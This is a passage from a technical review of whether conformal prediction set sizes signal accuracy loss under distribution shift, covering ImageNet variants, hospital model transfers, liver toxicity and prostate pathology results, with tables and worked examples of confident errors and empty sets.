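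Some of these comparisons are hard to interpret. ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A have only 200 classes instead of 1,000, which changes set sizes regardless of accuracy. The RAPS figures for the two ResNets also look inconsistent. ResNet-50's RAPS sets average 3.78 labels on the original images, 2.53 on the brightness images and 2.25 on ImageNet-V2, although its LAC and APS sets grow on both. Its RAPS coverage under Gaussian noise is 0.49 in the table of averages, but the separate figures for each severity average 0.64. (The column for those figures is labelled "Gaussian Blur", but its LAC values match the noise results.) Different penalty settings across runs would explain this, but that is a guess.

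Without the 200-class sets and the ResNets' RAPS results, 80 comparisons remain. Mean set size falls in five of them, all LAC results for transformers, and four are for the two ViT models.

### Re-collected photographs

ImageNet-V2 is the mildest test because nobody corrupted its photographs or chose them to be difficult. Every network still loses 10 to 13 points of accuracy on it.

| Network | Accuracy, ImageNet → V2 | LAC size | APS size |
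|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% → 63.2% | 2.05 → 2.46 | 9.1 → 15.8 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.0% → 67.0% | 1.79 → 2.08 | 6.4 → 11.6 |
| DeiT-S | 81.3% → 70.7% | 1.42 → 1.61 | 90.5 → 133.0 |
| DeiT-B | 83.8% → 73.3% | 1.24 → 1.34 | 11.6 → 18.2 |
| ViT-S | 81.3% → 70.3% | 1.37 → 1.48 | 4.5 → 8.2 |
| ViT-B | 84.6% → 74.0% | 1.19 → 1.22 | 4.6 → 9.1 |

Average set size grows as accuracy falls in every row, but the amount of growth varies a lot for similar losses of accuracy. ViT-B's APS sets nearly double in size, while its LAC sets gain three labels per hundred images. A team watching the LAC average would probably not notice that one answer in ten had gone from right to wrong.

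Changes this small are also easy to confuse with the effect of the calibration sample. In *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Long, Zhao and colleagues (2026) calibrated LAC for a ResNet-152 a thousand times, each time on a fresh sample of 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The mean set size on the remaining photographs averaged 1.8 labels, with a standard deviation of 0.2 between samples. Even without any shift, this variation equals most of ResNet-152's increase on ImageNet-V2. The team therefore has to measure the usual mean set size with the same threshold it uses in deployment, rather than take it from a published figure or an earlier calibration.

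LAC sets grow more under shift when the coverage target is stricter. In a separate experiment with a 99% target, Kasa and Taylor found that a ResNet-50's average LAC set size grew from 32.2 labels to 50.8 on ImageNet-V2, a factor of 1.58, compared with 1.20 at the 90% target. The accuracy loss was about 12 points, similar to the loss in the 90% experiment. When they trained a version of the network to produce small sets, its sets still grew by almost the same factor, from 29.9 labels to 47.0.

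CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, also has re-collected versions, called CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2. *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (Siahkali, Verma and Gupta, 2026) tested ten classifiers on both. With an 80% target and a fixed threshold, coverage fell to 66.2% on CIFAR-10.1 and 63.9% on CIFAR-10.2, and the mean set size was 0.89 on both. Mean set size can't be lower than coverage, because each covered image contributes at least one label. It was therefore at least about 0.80 on the original data, where coverage was about 80%, and rose by at most about 0.09 labels. Resetting the threshold with labelled photographs from the new datasets, to restore 80% coverage, raised the mean set size to 1.35 on CIFAR-10.1 and 1.48 on CIFAR-10.2.

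### Corrupted photographs

Contrast corruption gives the clearest disagreement between networks and scores.

| Network and score | Accuracy, clean → contrast | Coverage on contrast | Mean set size, clean → contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, LAC | 76.1% → 35.7% | 0.51 | 2.05 → 2.66 |
| ResNet-50, APS | 76.1% → 35.7% | 0.88 | 9.1 → 177.8 |
| ViT-B, LAC | 84.6% → 65.1% | 0.68 | 1.19 → 1.04 |
| ViT-B, APS | 84.6% → 65.1% | 0.91 | 4.6 → 82.5 |

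ViT-B loses almost 20 points of accuracy, yet its LAC sets get smaller. This can happen because LAC includes only labels whose probabilities reach the cut-off, so when few do, the set is small or even empty. With APS, the same network's sets on the same images are 18 times as large as before the shift.

Ranking the test sets by accuracy loss and by mean set size, then comparing the two rankings, shows whether this pattern holds across shifts. A rank correlation of +1 means that a larger accuracy loss always comes with larger sets, and −1 means that it always comes with smaller ones. Kasa and Taylor don't report this correlation, so the values below are new calculations from their figures for the six test sets with 1,000 classes: the original images, ImageNet-V2 and the four corruptions.

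| Network | LAC | APS | RAPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | +0.77 | +0.77 | left out |
| ResNet-152 | +0.77 | +0.94 | left out |
| DeiT-S | +0.99 | +1.00 | +1.00 |
| DeiT-B | +0.29 | +0.71 | +0.71 |
| ViT-S | −0.26 | +0.94 | +1.00 |
| ViT-B | −0.79 | +0.94 | +0.94 |

With APS and RAPS, every correlation between average set size and accuracy loss is strongly positive. With LAC, the result depends on the network. Among the 15 possible pairs of the six test sets, the test set with lower accuracy has the larger LAC sets in 12 pairs for ResNet-50 but in only two for ViT-B.

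However, six points are very few. Two unrelated rankings of six items would show a correlation of 0.77 or stronger, positive or negative, about one time in ten. The points also aren't independent, because the four corruptions start from the same photographs. Leaving out just the contrast test set changes the LAC correlation from −0.26 to +0.30 for ViT-S and from +0.29 to +0.62 for DeiT-B, while ViT-B's stays negative, at −0.63. The table is good evidence that LAC behaves differently from APS on these transformers, but it doesn't reliably show how strong any one relationship is.

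Accuracy and set size on clean images don't predict which networks have the problem. DeiT-S and ViT-S have nearly the same accuracy on the original images (81.29% and 81.30%) and similar average LAC set sizes (1.42 and 1.37 labels). Yet under shift, LAC set size follows accuracy almost perfectly for DeiT-S and hardly at all for ViT-S.

APS does better partly because it loses less coverage. ViT-B's APS coverage stays between 0.88 and 0.91 on all five shifted datasets. When coverage stays steady while accuracy falls, more prediction sets must contain multiple labels. On the contrast images, APS has 91.3% coverage and the model has 65.1% accuracy, so at least 26% of the prediction sets must contain two or more labels. For LAC, which has 68.2% coverage, the same calculation gives a minimum of only 3%.

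### From a set size to an accuracy

Even with a correct ranking, a team can't tell how much accuracy the model has lost. ResNet-50's LAC sets average 2.52 labels on the brightness images, where its accuracy is 65.0%, and 2.66 on the contrast images, where its accuracy is 35.7%. The sets are only 0.14 labels larger on the contrast images, although accuracy is 29 points lower. A team that used the brightness results to estimate accuracy from set size would badly overestimate accuracy on the contrast images.

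APS has the opposite problem, since its sets can grow enormously when accuracy falls only moderately. DeiT-B averages 216 labels on the contrast images and 43 on the motion-blurred ones, even though its accuracy is higher on the contrast images (72.9% compared with 63.0%). Coverage on the contrast images is 98.4%, well above the target, so the sets are larger than they need to be. For ViT-B, accuracy is almost the same on blurred and contrast images (66.6% and 65.1%), but the mean set size is 27 and 83 labels, respectively. Accuracy did fall in all these cases, but set size is a misleading measure of how far.

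APS sizes react this strongly because they depend on the long tail of unlikely labels, which has little to do with which label comes first. DeiT-S and ViT-S have nearly identical accuracy, but their APS sets average 90.5 and 4.5 labels on the original images. Fillioux, Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues (2024), in *Are foundation models for computer vision good conformal predictors?*, show the same sensitivity within a single model. They applied temperature scaling, which here flattened the probabilities slightly without changing their order, so accuracy stayed the same. For DINOv2-B on ordinary ImageNet images, the mean APS set grew from 7.5 to 10.5 labels, while the mean LAC set stayed at 1.36. A shift that disturbs only the tail could likewise raise the APS average by 40% without reducing accuracy.

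APS can also react too little, as it does with watermarks. ImageNet-W is the ImageNet validation set with a translucent watermark added to the images. Many vision models have learned to treat this watermark as a clue to the label. ImageNet-W has the full 1,000 classes, and Kasa and Taylor tested it separately.

| ResNet-50 on | Accuracy | APS coverage | APS size | LAC size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
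| Original images | 76.1% | 0.90 | 9.1 | 2.05 |
| ImageNet-W | 48.7% | 0.73 | 12.8 | 3.07 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 63.2% | 0.86 | 15.8 | 2.46 |
| Brightness | 65.0% | 0.90 | 28.4 | 2.52 |

The watermark lowers ResNet-50's accuracy by 27 points, about twice as much as the move to ImageNet-V2, but the APS sets grow less. Ranking the three shifts by APS set size alone would make the watermark the mildest, when it is by far the worst. Ranking by LAC set size correctly places the watermark as the worst but reverses the other two. The watermark hardly lowers ViT-B's accuracy, which is 79.3%, and ViT-B's sets are about as large as on the brightness images. Adding ImageNet-W as a seventh test set leaves the correlations broadly the same, at +0.68 for ResNet-50 with LAC, −0.73 for ViT-B with LAC and +0.93 for ViT-B with APS.

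More accurate networks have smaller sets on the same images, but this doesn't show that set size tracks accuracy in monitoring, where one model sees changing images. On the original ImageNet images, ordering the six networks from smallest to largest mean LAC set size also orders them from most to least accurate. Fillioux and colleagues found a similar trend among 17 models. ViT-B is the most accurate of the six networks and has the smallest sets, yet its LAC sets shrink when it makes more mistakes.

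### Drawings and deliberately difficult photographs

ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A reduce accuracy more than most of the corruptions do. Kasa and Taylor's ResNet-50 has an accuracy of only 0.03% on ImageNet-A, by construction. Its LAC sets average 3.08 labels there, about the same as on the motion-blurred images, where accuracy is 36.2%. ViT-B's LAC sets average 0.95 labels on ImageNet-R, so at least one set in twenty is empty. On average, the sets are smaller than on the original images, even though accuracy drops from 84.6% to 56.8%.

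The 200 classes make it hard to know how much of this the shift itself causes. Restricting a network to those 200 labels leaves fewer that a set can include, and raises their probabilities when they are rescaled to sum to one. That probably explains why DeiT-S's APS sets shrink from 90.5 labels on the original images to 73.5 on ImageNet-R and 69.4 on ImageNet-A, the only two cases in the main results where APS sets shrink.

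The choice of score can also determine whether sets grow or shrink on these images. Siahkali and colleagues set a 90% coverage target for ResNet-50 and used a score based on the margin, which is the gap between a label's raw output and the highest raw output among the other labels. With the fixed threshold, the sets on ImageNet-R averaged 0.62 labels. Meeting the target on the original images required an average of at least about 0.90 labels, so the sets shrank by about 31% or more. With LAC, Kasa and Taylor's ResNet-50 sets grew from 2.05 labels to 3.37 on the same dataset.

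### As the damage gets worse

Averages over the five severity levels can hide large differences between them. Kasa and Taylor report coverage, but not set size, for each level. Under contrast corruption, LAC coverage for ResNet-50 falls from 0.81 at the mildest level to 0.75, 0.63, 0.30 and finally 0.07. ViT-B's coverage is still 0.80 at the third level, then falls to 0.64 and 0.28. Most of the drop in coverage comes in the last two steps, where a warning would be most useful.

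In their later study, Kasa and colleagues examined set sizes for all 19 corruptions in ImageNet-C and several architectures. They report that without their entropy-based scaling, set sizes vary little whatever the coverage, which they consider undesirable because larger sets are supposed to convey greater uncertainty. Their ImageNet-C stream gave almost the same result whether it switched abruptly between the mildest and the most severe corruptions or changed severity gradually. LAC sets averaged 2.8 labels with abrupt switches and 3.1 with gradual changes, and coverage was 0.59 in both cases.

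Coverage can also fall under mild corruption without a visible change in set size. Long and colleagues measured coverage of 0.874 for their ResNet-152 on the least severe motion blur. The median set size over 200 calibration samples was 1.8 labels, the same to one decimal place as the mean on clean images. Under Gaussian noise, coverage fell from 0.87 at the first severity level to 0.50 at the fifth.

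Siahkali and colleagues report the most detailed results by strength of shift, though for much smaller networks and images. They applied random changes of contrast and brightness, small displacements and noise to MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and a single number set the strength of the shift. They targeted 80% coverage and used the margin as the conformal score.

They report few accuracies, but the coverage of another of their methods gives a range for accuracy. That method gives about 80% of the images a set containing only the model's top label and gives the rest an empty set. Its coverage is the share of all images on which the top label was both kept and right. Accuracy is at least this share, and could be about 20 points higher if the top label was right on every image with an empty set. The fourth column below shows this range, and the last column shows the mean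 set size after recalibration with labels from the shifted images.

| Dataset and strength of shift | Coverage, fixed threshold | Mean size, fixed threshold | Accuracy (approximate range) | Mean size, recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.7 | 72% | 0.73 | 78–98% | 0.81 |
| MNIST, 1.6 | 37% | 0.45 | 51–71% | 3.18 |
| MNIST, 2.0 | 24% | 0.41 | 33–53% | 5.52 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.3 | 76% | 0.91 | 70–90% | 1.02 |
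| CIFAR-10, 0.9 | 52% | 0.86 | 49–69% | 2.34 |
| CIFAR-10, 1.5 | 30% | 0.83 | 29–49% | 5.06 |
| CIFAR-100, 0.3 | 75% | 4.52 | 42–62% | 5.76 |
| CIFAR-100, 0.5 | 67% | 4.95 | 33–53% | 10.34 |
| CIFAR-100, 0.7 | 56% | 5.01 | 26–46% | 17.05 |

On MNIST, accuracy falls by about 25 points or more between the weakest and the strongest shift, and the average set shrinks by almost half, to 0.41 labels. At that average, at least 59% of the images must have received an empty set. On CIFAR-10, accuracy falls by about 20 points or more, and the average set shrinks by only 0.08 labels. An alarm triggered only by larger sets would miss both accuracy drops. One that also responded to smaller sets, or counted empty ones, would easily detect the change on MNIST, but the change on CIFAR-10 would be harder to catch.

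The CIFAR-100 results match the usual advice only in direction. With a fixed threshold, the sets grow by 11% as coverage falls by 19 points, whereas the recalibrated sets triple in size. Recalibrated set size rises steadily on all three datasets, so the shifted images do become harder for the classifiers, and set size can reflect this. With a fixed threshold, average set size reflects almost none of it.

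The low target and the score both contribute to the shrinking. When a model is right on more than 80% of its calibration images, an 80% target sets a threshold that a label passes only if it ranks above every other label, so no set can hold more than one label, as with LAC on two-label tasks. Sets have more room to grow with Kasa and Taylor's 90% target on 1,000 classes, at least for the ResNets.

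### Foundation models

Foundation models are large networks that learn general features from huge image collections and then need only a small addition for each task. Fillioux and colleagues froze such models, trained one classification layer on top of each, and calibrated on ImageNet with a 90% coverage target. They report results under shift for three models: DINOv2-B, trained on images alone; CLIP, trained on images paired with text; and VICReg, a convolutional network also trained without labels. ImageNet-Sketch is another set of test images for the ImageNet classes. The table gives mean LAC set sizes, with coverage in brackets.

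| Test set | DINOv2-B | CLIP | VICReg |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1.36 (0.90) | 3.03 (0.90) | 3.08 (0.90) |
| ImageNet-V2 | 1.38 (0.88) | 2.88 (0.88) | 3.15 (0.87) |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 1.35 (0.88) | 3.16 (0.88) | 3.49 (0.83) |
| ImageNet-R | 1.31 (0.87) | 3.38 (0.89) | 5.84 (0.76) |
| ImageNet-A | 1.63 (0.65) | 6.79 (0.65) | 8.43 (0.53) |

Fillioux and colleagues give no accuracies for the shifted images, so their results can only show whether set size follows coverage. VICReg's sets grow with each drop in coverage. DINOv2-B and CLIP have the same coverage on ImageNet-A, but CLIP's sets more than double in size while DINOv2-B's grow by a fifth, though the DINOv2-B average varied a great deal between repetitions. An alarm rule shared by both models, such as a 50% increase in mean set size, would detect the loss of coverage in CLIP but miss the same loss in DINOv2-B.

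APS again held coverage much better on ImageNet-A, at 0.88 to 0.91, with 25 to 60 labels per set. But on ImageNet-V2, the mean APS set shrank from 9.5 labels to 6.8 for CLIP and from 13.5 to 12.5 for VICReg, while coverage slipped to 0.86 and 0.87. None of Kasa and Taylor's six networks showed this pattern on any 1,000-class test set. APS sets can't shrink if the probabilities only flatten, so the two models must have been more confident on at least some of these images than on the original ones.

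The training procedure may explain the smaller APS sets. Fillioux and colleagues write that they adapted each model to ImageNet, but also that they tested it on the version of ImageNet used for adaptation and repeated this for every variant, so it is unclear which images they trained on. If they trained the top layer only on ordinary ImageNet, the smaller sets are a counterexample to the idea that APS set size at least changes in the right direction. If they trained it separately on each variant, the models had already learned from images like those in the test. That would make them more confident on those images and would also explain why coverage on ImageNet-R is so much higher than in Kasa and Taylor's results. A hospital or bank that keeps its old model when the data change would not have the advantage of training on the new data.

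## Does set size follow accuracy under covariate and subpopulation shift in the field?

Few studies of naturally shifted data report accuracy, coverage and mean set size both before and after the shift, and the two that come closest have different results. In one, a model for prostate biopsies lost accuracy on rare kinds of tissue, and its prediction sets grew. In the other, a model for liver toxicity did little better than chance on new molecules, but its sets stayed about the same size. Several other studies don't report set sizes on the original data, so we can't tell from them whether the sets grew.

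### Intervals that cannot widen

With some nonconformity scores, set size can't change under any covariate shift. The simplest example comes from regression, where conformal prediction returns an interval around a predicted number. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) used 1,503 measurements of the noise from NASA airfoils (wing sections). A linear model predicted the noise level from five inputs, such as the frequency and the angle of the airfoil. The nonconformity score was the absolute error, so each interval extends a threshold distance, q, on either side of the prediction. Every interval therefore has length 2q, whatever the input.

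They then resampled the test data so that low frequencies and high values of one airflow measurement became more common. The relation between the inputs and the noise stayed the same, so this is a pure covariate shift. Over 5,000 repetitions with a 90% target and a fixed threshold q, coverage averaged 90.2% on the original test data and 82.2% on the shifted data, but the interval lengths did not differ. They did not report average error, but the predictions got worse in that the share that missed by more than q rose from 9.8% to 17.8%. S is constant here, so the covariance in the formula for mean set size is zero.

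Most classification scores let set size vary between inputs, so a classifier's sets can respond to a shift. Interval lengths in regression can respond too, if the team uses the new inputs to adjust the threshold. Tibshirani and colleagues gave more weight to calibration examples that resembled the shifted data, and coverage returned to 90.8% with the exact weights and 91.0% with weights estimated from unlabelled inputs. The intervals with exact weights were longer than unweighted ones built from an equivalent amount of data, so their length reflected the shift without new labels, although the threshold was no longer fixed.

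### Models moved between hospitals

Tuwani and Beam (2023), in *Safe and reliable transport of prediction models to new healthcare settings*, compared fixed and weighted thresholds on intensive-care records from the eICU database. They trained models at one American hospital and applied them at another. The models predicted whether a patient would die, which of eight conditions the patient had, and how many more days the patient would stay. For the first two tasks, they measured performance with the AUROC, which for a yes-or-no question is the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect ranking.

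| Task | Transfers that lowered performance | Transfers with coverage below 90%, fixed → weighted | Mean size, fixed → weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 87% | 63% → 5% | 1.31 → 1.64 labels |
| Conditions | 98% | 78% → 27% | 4.85 → 6.81 labels |
| Remaining stay | 58% | 60% → 10% | 7.9 → 34.0 days |

Some of the coverage shortfalls would occur without any shift, because coverage in a limited sample of patients varies around 90% by chance. But the fixed threshold fell short by as much as 30 points in some transfers. The last column gives set sizes only for the new hospitals, not for the hospitals where the models were trained. These sizes show that the fixed-threshold sets were too small, but not whether they had grown.

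The weighted sets did get larger, and a hospital could compute them without labels, but their size reflects more than accuracy. Weighted conformal prediction treats the new patient as one more example with an infinitely bad score, and weights that example by how typical the patient is of the new hospital rather than the old one. Suppose the calibration patients' weights add up to 50 and the new patient's weight is 10. The new patient then has 10/60, or 17%, of the total weight. With a 90% target, only 10% of the weight may lie above the threshold, so the threshold becomes infinite and the set includes every label.

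This can happen even if the model is perfectly accurate for that patient. It was probably common in these experiments, because a classifier could identify a patient's hospital with an average AUROC of 0.94. For the eight conditions, the weighted set often included every label. A large weighted set can therefore mean that the new patients are unlike the old ones, that the model is worse for them, or both.

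### Cameras, cells and satellites

*WILDS* (2020) collects datasets with shifts that arose in practice and reports how much performance models lose on each. Kasa and colleagues calibrated LAC for the models released with it, using data from the original distribution and a 90% coverage target, and then applied the same threshold to the shifted data. The table combines their coverage and set sizes with the performance figures from *WILDS*.

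| Dataset | Labels | Shift | Accuracy, original → shifted | Coverage, shifted | Mean set size, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | 182 animal species | New camera locations | 75.7% → 71.6% | 0.84 | 3.9 |
| RxRx1 | 1,139 genetic treatments of cells | New laboratory batches | 39.8% → 29.9% | 0.84 | 81.8 |
| FMoW | 62 types of land or building use | Satellite images from later years | 48.6% → 32.3% (worst region) | 0.87 | 6.2 |

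Kasa and colleagues don't report set sizes on the original data for these three datasets, so we can't tell whether the sets grew. The accuracy loss is also unclear for RxRx1 and FMoW, because the "original" accuracy comes from a different model, which trained partly on data from the new batches or years. Only the iWildCam row compares the same model on old and new data. Its accuracy fell by only four points, but its macro F1, which gives rare species as much weight as common ones, fell from 47.0 to 31.0.

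Coverage and accuracy don't show whether the sets grew on iWildCam either. If coverage on the original cameras was at its 90% target, at least 14% of the sets there had to contain more than one species, since accuracy was 75.7%. On the new cameras, with 84% coverage and 71.6% accuracy, the minimum is about 12%. Coverage fell by more than accuracy did, so these figures are possible without larger sets.

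The measured sizes also vary between runs. In a separate comparison, Kasa and colleagues report a mean set size of 3.5 species, instead of 3.9, for the same fixed-threshold procedure on the new cameras. They don't explain the difference, which may come from a different calibration split. A real increase of 0.4 species would be hard to distinguish from this variation.

*Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts* (2026) also found that a threshold set on iWildCam's old cameras gives too little coverage on new ones. It sampled 20 old and 20 new camera locations in each of 30 trials, and average coverage fell clearly below the target, this time 80%. *Conformal Prediction under Levy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (2025) enlarged the sets to guard against shift and needed roughly seven species per set to reach 90% coverage on the new cameras. That is nearly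 twice the size of the fixed-threshold sets, although the two studies may differ in their models and scores.

### New molecules

The liver toxicity study reports enough to compare set sizes before and after a shift. In *Reliability-aware molecular screening for drug-induced liver injury in predictive toxicology*, Jin, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network on a collection of 475 molecules to predict whether a molecule can injure the liver. They built the prediction sets using LAC with a 90% coverage target. The internal test molecules came from the same collection but had different core structures from the training molecules. They applied the model and its threshold to two other collections, DILIst (140 molecules) and DILIrank 2.0 (216 molecules).

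| | Internal | DILIst | DILIrank 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.862 | 0.598 | 0.598 |
| Coverage | 93.7% | 83.4% | 75.7% |
| Mean set size | 1.52 | 1.53 | 1.43 |
| Share of sets with one label | 48% | 47% | 57% |
| Accuracy of the one-label sets | about 86% | about 65% | about 57% |

Jin and colleagues report AUROC rather than accuracy for the external molecules, so we calculated the last row from coverage and the share of one-label sets. There are only two labels and no set was empty, so a set misses the true label only when it contains just the wrong one. On DILIst, one-label sets are correct about 65% of the time, while labelling every molecule there harmful would be correct 66% of the time.

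An alarm triggered by larger sets would not have detected this on either collection. Mean set size was practically unchanged on DILIst and 0.09 labels smaller on DILIrank 2.0. That decrease is not strong evidence that the sets shrank, because the internal mean varied between splits with a standard deviation of 0.16.

The model's probabilities explain why. Its Brier score on DILIrank 2.0 was 0.348. This score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (0 or 1), so lower is better, and predicting 50% for every molecule would score 0.25. The model must therefore often have been confident and wrong, and a confident wrong prediction produces a one-label set just as a confident right one does.

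Jin and colleagues also tried a rule designed to enlarge sets for unfamiliar molecules. It compares each molecule with the training data and can use a looser threshold for the less familiar half. Mean set size under this rule was 1.60 internally, 1.66 on DILIst and 1.53 on DILIrank 2.0, so sets were still smallest, on average, on the collection where coverage was worst. Under this rule, coverage on DILIrank 2.0 was 97% for harmful molecules but only 64% for harmless ones.

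This was not a pure covariate shift, because the two collections used different criteria to classify molecules as harmful. The share of harmful molecules also differed, at about 50% in the original collection and 66% in DILIst. Some of the lost accuracy may therefore come from concept shift, which can't affect set size. A team using set size as an alarm would not know which kind of shift it faced, so this explanation would not help it.

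### Unusual tissue and new scanners

Olsson, Kartasalo and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction*, found the opposite in a model that detects prostate cancer. They based the score on the predicted probability, as LAC does, and set separate thresholds for benign tissue and cancer, with a target of 99.9%. They kept these thresholds when testing the model on 794 ordinary biopsies and on 179 with rare kinds of tissue, such as benign growths that resemble cancer.

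Accuracy fell from 98.2% on the ordinary biopsies to 75.4% on the rare tissue. The share of sets with both labels rose from 22% to 80%, and no set was empty in either group, so the mean set size rose from 1.22 to 1.80. Coverage fell only from 99.9% to 98.3%, because most of the model's wrong answers came with a two-label set, which included the right answer.

This is better evidence for the usual advice than the AWS demonstration, where the difficult questions were those the model had low confidence on. Olsson and colleagues chose the rare biopsies by tissue type, so the selection itself did not force the sets to grow. However, they assembled a group of cases that pathologists find difficult. A hospital would normally see such cases mixed with many ordinary ones, so average set size would rise much less.

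The strict target probably helped. The calibration data contained 471 benign biopsies and 366 with cancer. With so few examples, a 99.9% target excludes a label only if it fits the new biopsy worse than it fit any calibration biopsy that truly had that label. Even a modest loss of confidence can then turn a one-label set into a two-label set. Jin and colleagues used a 90% target, which requires less confidence for a one-label set. A weakness of the strict target is that each threshold depends on a single calibration biopsy.

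Set size was also a poor guide to how much accuracy fell. For five kinds of benign tissue, every biopsy received both labels, the largest possible set. Among the three most common, the model's accuracy was 95% for basal cell hyperplasia, 76% for atrophy and 56% for adenosis. With only two labels, mean set size can't distinguish a group that the model classifies accurately but with large sets from one where its accuracy is close to chance.

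Olsson and colleagues also tested new equipment, which is a more common problem than rare tissue. They used 449 biopsies scanned on a different machine and two collections, of 330 and 1,220 biopsies, in which both the scanner and the laboratory were new. On the 449 biopsies, the share of sets that missed the true label exceeded the tolerated rate at every target. A statistical test comparing the model's predictions with those from calibration could detect the change with 49 biopsies from the new scanner, and with 10 or 12 when the laboratory was also new. But the main article gives neither the accuracy nor the rates of empty and two-label sets for these collections, so we can't tell from it whether a change of scanner makes the sets grow.

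### Changed group proportions

There is even less direct evidence on subpopulation shift. Wang, Bakman and colleagues (2025) ran the closest experiment in *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts*. They used a method called BREEDS to sort ImageNet classes into 26 groups of three related classes. They calibrated LAC for a vision transformer on an even mixture of the groups, with a 95% coverage target, and then applied the same threshold to 100 test mixtures, most of them dominated by a few groups. Coverage fell below the target when hard groups became more common and rose above it when easy groups did.

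The main results give coverage for these mixtures, but not accuracy or mean set size. Reporting 26 accuracies and 26 mean set sizes would be enough to calculate both quantities for any mixture, as in the two-group example.

The table gives accuracies and mean set sizes for a few groups in the prostate study, calculated from the counts that Olsson and colleagues report.

| Biopsies | Number | Accuracy | Mean set size |
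|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, benign | 440 | 99.1% | 1.28 |
| Ordinary, cancer | 354 | 97.2% | 1.14 |
| Rare, benign | 108 | 68.5% | 1.98 |
| Rare, cancer | 71 | 85.9% | 1.52 |

Among the rare biopsies, the model is less accurate on the benign ones and gives them larger sets, so if they became more common, mean set size would rise as accuracy fell. Among the ordinary biopsies, the model is less accurate on cancers but gives them smaller sets. Raising the share of cancers from the current 45% to 80%, the share among biopsies from the different scanner, would lower accuracy from 98.2% to 97.6% and mean set size from 1.22 to 1.17 if nothing else changed. That drop in accuracy is small, and the difference between the two groups rests on only 14 errors. Still, with the same model and thresholds, mean set size can rise or fall as accuracy falls, depending on which groups become more common.

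The result is more encouraging for cancer grading, where the grade the model gets right most often also has the smallest share of ambiguous sets. The model assigns each cancer one of five grades of severity. It is right on 85% of grade 1 cancers, but on only 39% to 62% of cancers in the other grades. With an 80% target, 26% of grade 1 cancers receive a set that holds several grades including the right one, compared with 50% to 71% for the other grades.

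A different mix of grades should therefore change both measures in the expected directions. In the biopsies from Karolinska University Hospital, one of the collections with a new scanner and laboratory, grade 1 made up 29% of the cancers, compared with 49% in the ordinary test set. Applying the Karolinska mix to the ordinary results lowers accuracy from 67% to 58% and raises the share of these ambiguous sets from 43% to 51%. This calculation assumes that cancers of the same grade look the same at both hospitals, so it excludes any effect of the new scanner and laboratory.

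Some subpopulation shifts would lower accuracy by much more. *WILDS* includes a model that classifies online comments as toxic or not, with an accuracy of 92.2% overall but only 56.0% in its worst group. *WILDS* doesn't measure prediction sets, but under the limits on LAC with two labels, no set could hold more than one label at a 90% target, because overall accuracy is higher than the target. If all new comments came from the worst group, coverage could be at most 56%, while mean set size would either stay just below one or fall, depending on how confident the model is about those comments.

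Averages can also hide what happens to a small group. *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (2026) describes this problem for medical models when few patients have the condition being predicted. A single threshold then depends mostly on the scores of patients without the condition, so overall coverage can stay near its target while coverage for patients with the condition falls far below it. Mean set size would be similarly insensitive. If 2% of patients have the condition and all their sets grow from one label to two, the mean rises by only 0.02.

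## When do sets stay small while coverage collapses?

When the model assigns nearly all the probability to a wrong label, only that label passes the threshold, so the set contains one wrong answer. If a shift brings in many inputs like this, accuracy and coverage fall together while mean set size stays the same or drops.

Suppose a patient has diagnosis C, and the hospital scans the lesion on two machines, one of them new. The new machine leaves a bright border on its images. In the training data, most scans with a similar border showed diagnosis A.

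| | A | B | C | D | E | LAC set | APS set | RAPS set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old scanner | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.03 | A, C | A, B, C, D | A, B, C |
| New scanner | 0.97 | 0.008 | 0.015 | 0.004 | 0.003 | A | A | A |

The border raises the network's raw output, or logit, for A. The softmax function turns the five logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the total. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, which the exponential magnifies, so a lead of 4.2 over C gives A about 65 times C's probability. C's probability is 0.015, so LAC's cut-off of 0.20 would have to be 13 times lower to include it. APS and RAPS also stop at A, because A's probability of 0.97 is already past their cut-off of 0.95.

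Each of the three sets has shrunk to one label and no longer contains the right diagnosis. Without knowing the right diagnosis, the hospital can't distinguish these sets from the one-label set of an easy scan that the model gets right.

Softmax divides all the probability among the known labels, even if the image is unlike anything in the training data. Akhavan Attar, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Softmax Is Not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* that unfamiliar inputs can land in regions of the network's internal representation where one label dominates. Correcting the network's confidence on familiar data doesn't reliably prevent this.

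### Confident errors and empty sets

Empty sets can also keep the average small while coverage falls, but they mean something different. The table compares two ways a batch of 100 scans could go wrong under LAC.

| | Before the shift | Confident errors | Empty sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| No label | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| One label, right | 80 | 60 | 30 |
| One label, wrong | 10 | 35 | 5 |
| Two labels, one of them right | 10 | 5 | 35 |
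| Mean set size | 1.10 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| Coverage | 90% | 65% | 65% |

The two failures have the same mean set size and the same coverage. Counting the sets of each size distinguishes them without true labels, since one batch has 30 empty sets and the other has none. However, the batch with confident errors looks much like the batch before the shift, with 95 one-label sets instead of 90. A hospital that tracked the distribution of sizes would notice the empty sets but probably not the confident errors.

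Akhavan Attar and colleagues make a similar distinction in their criteria for unfamiliar inputs. They accept either a larger set or an empty set as a sign of uncertainty, and treat a small, non-empty set as a failure.

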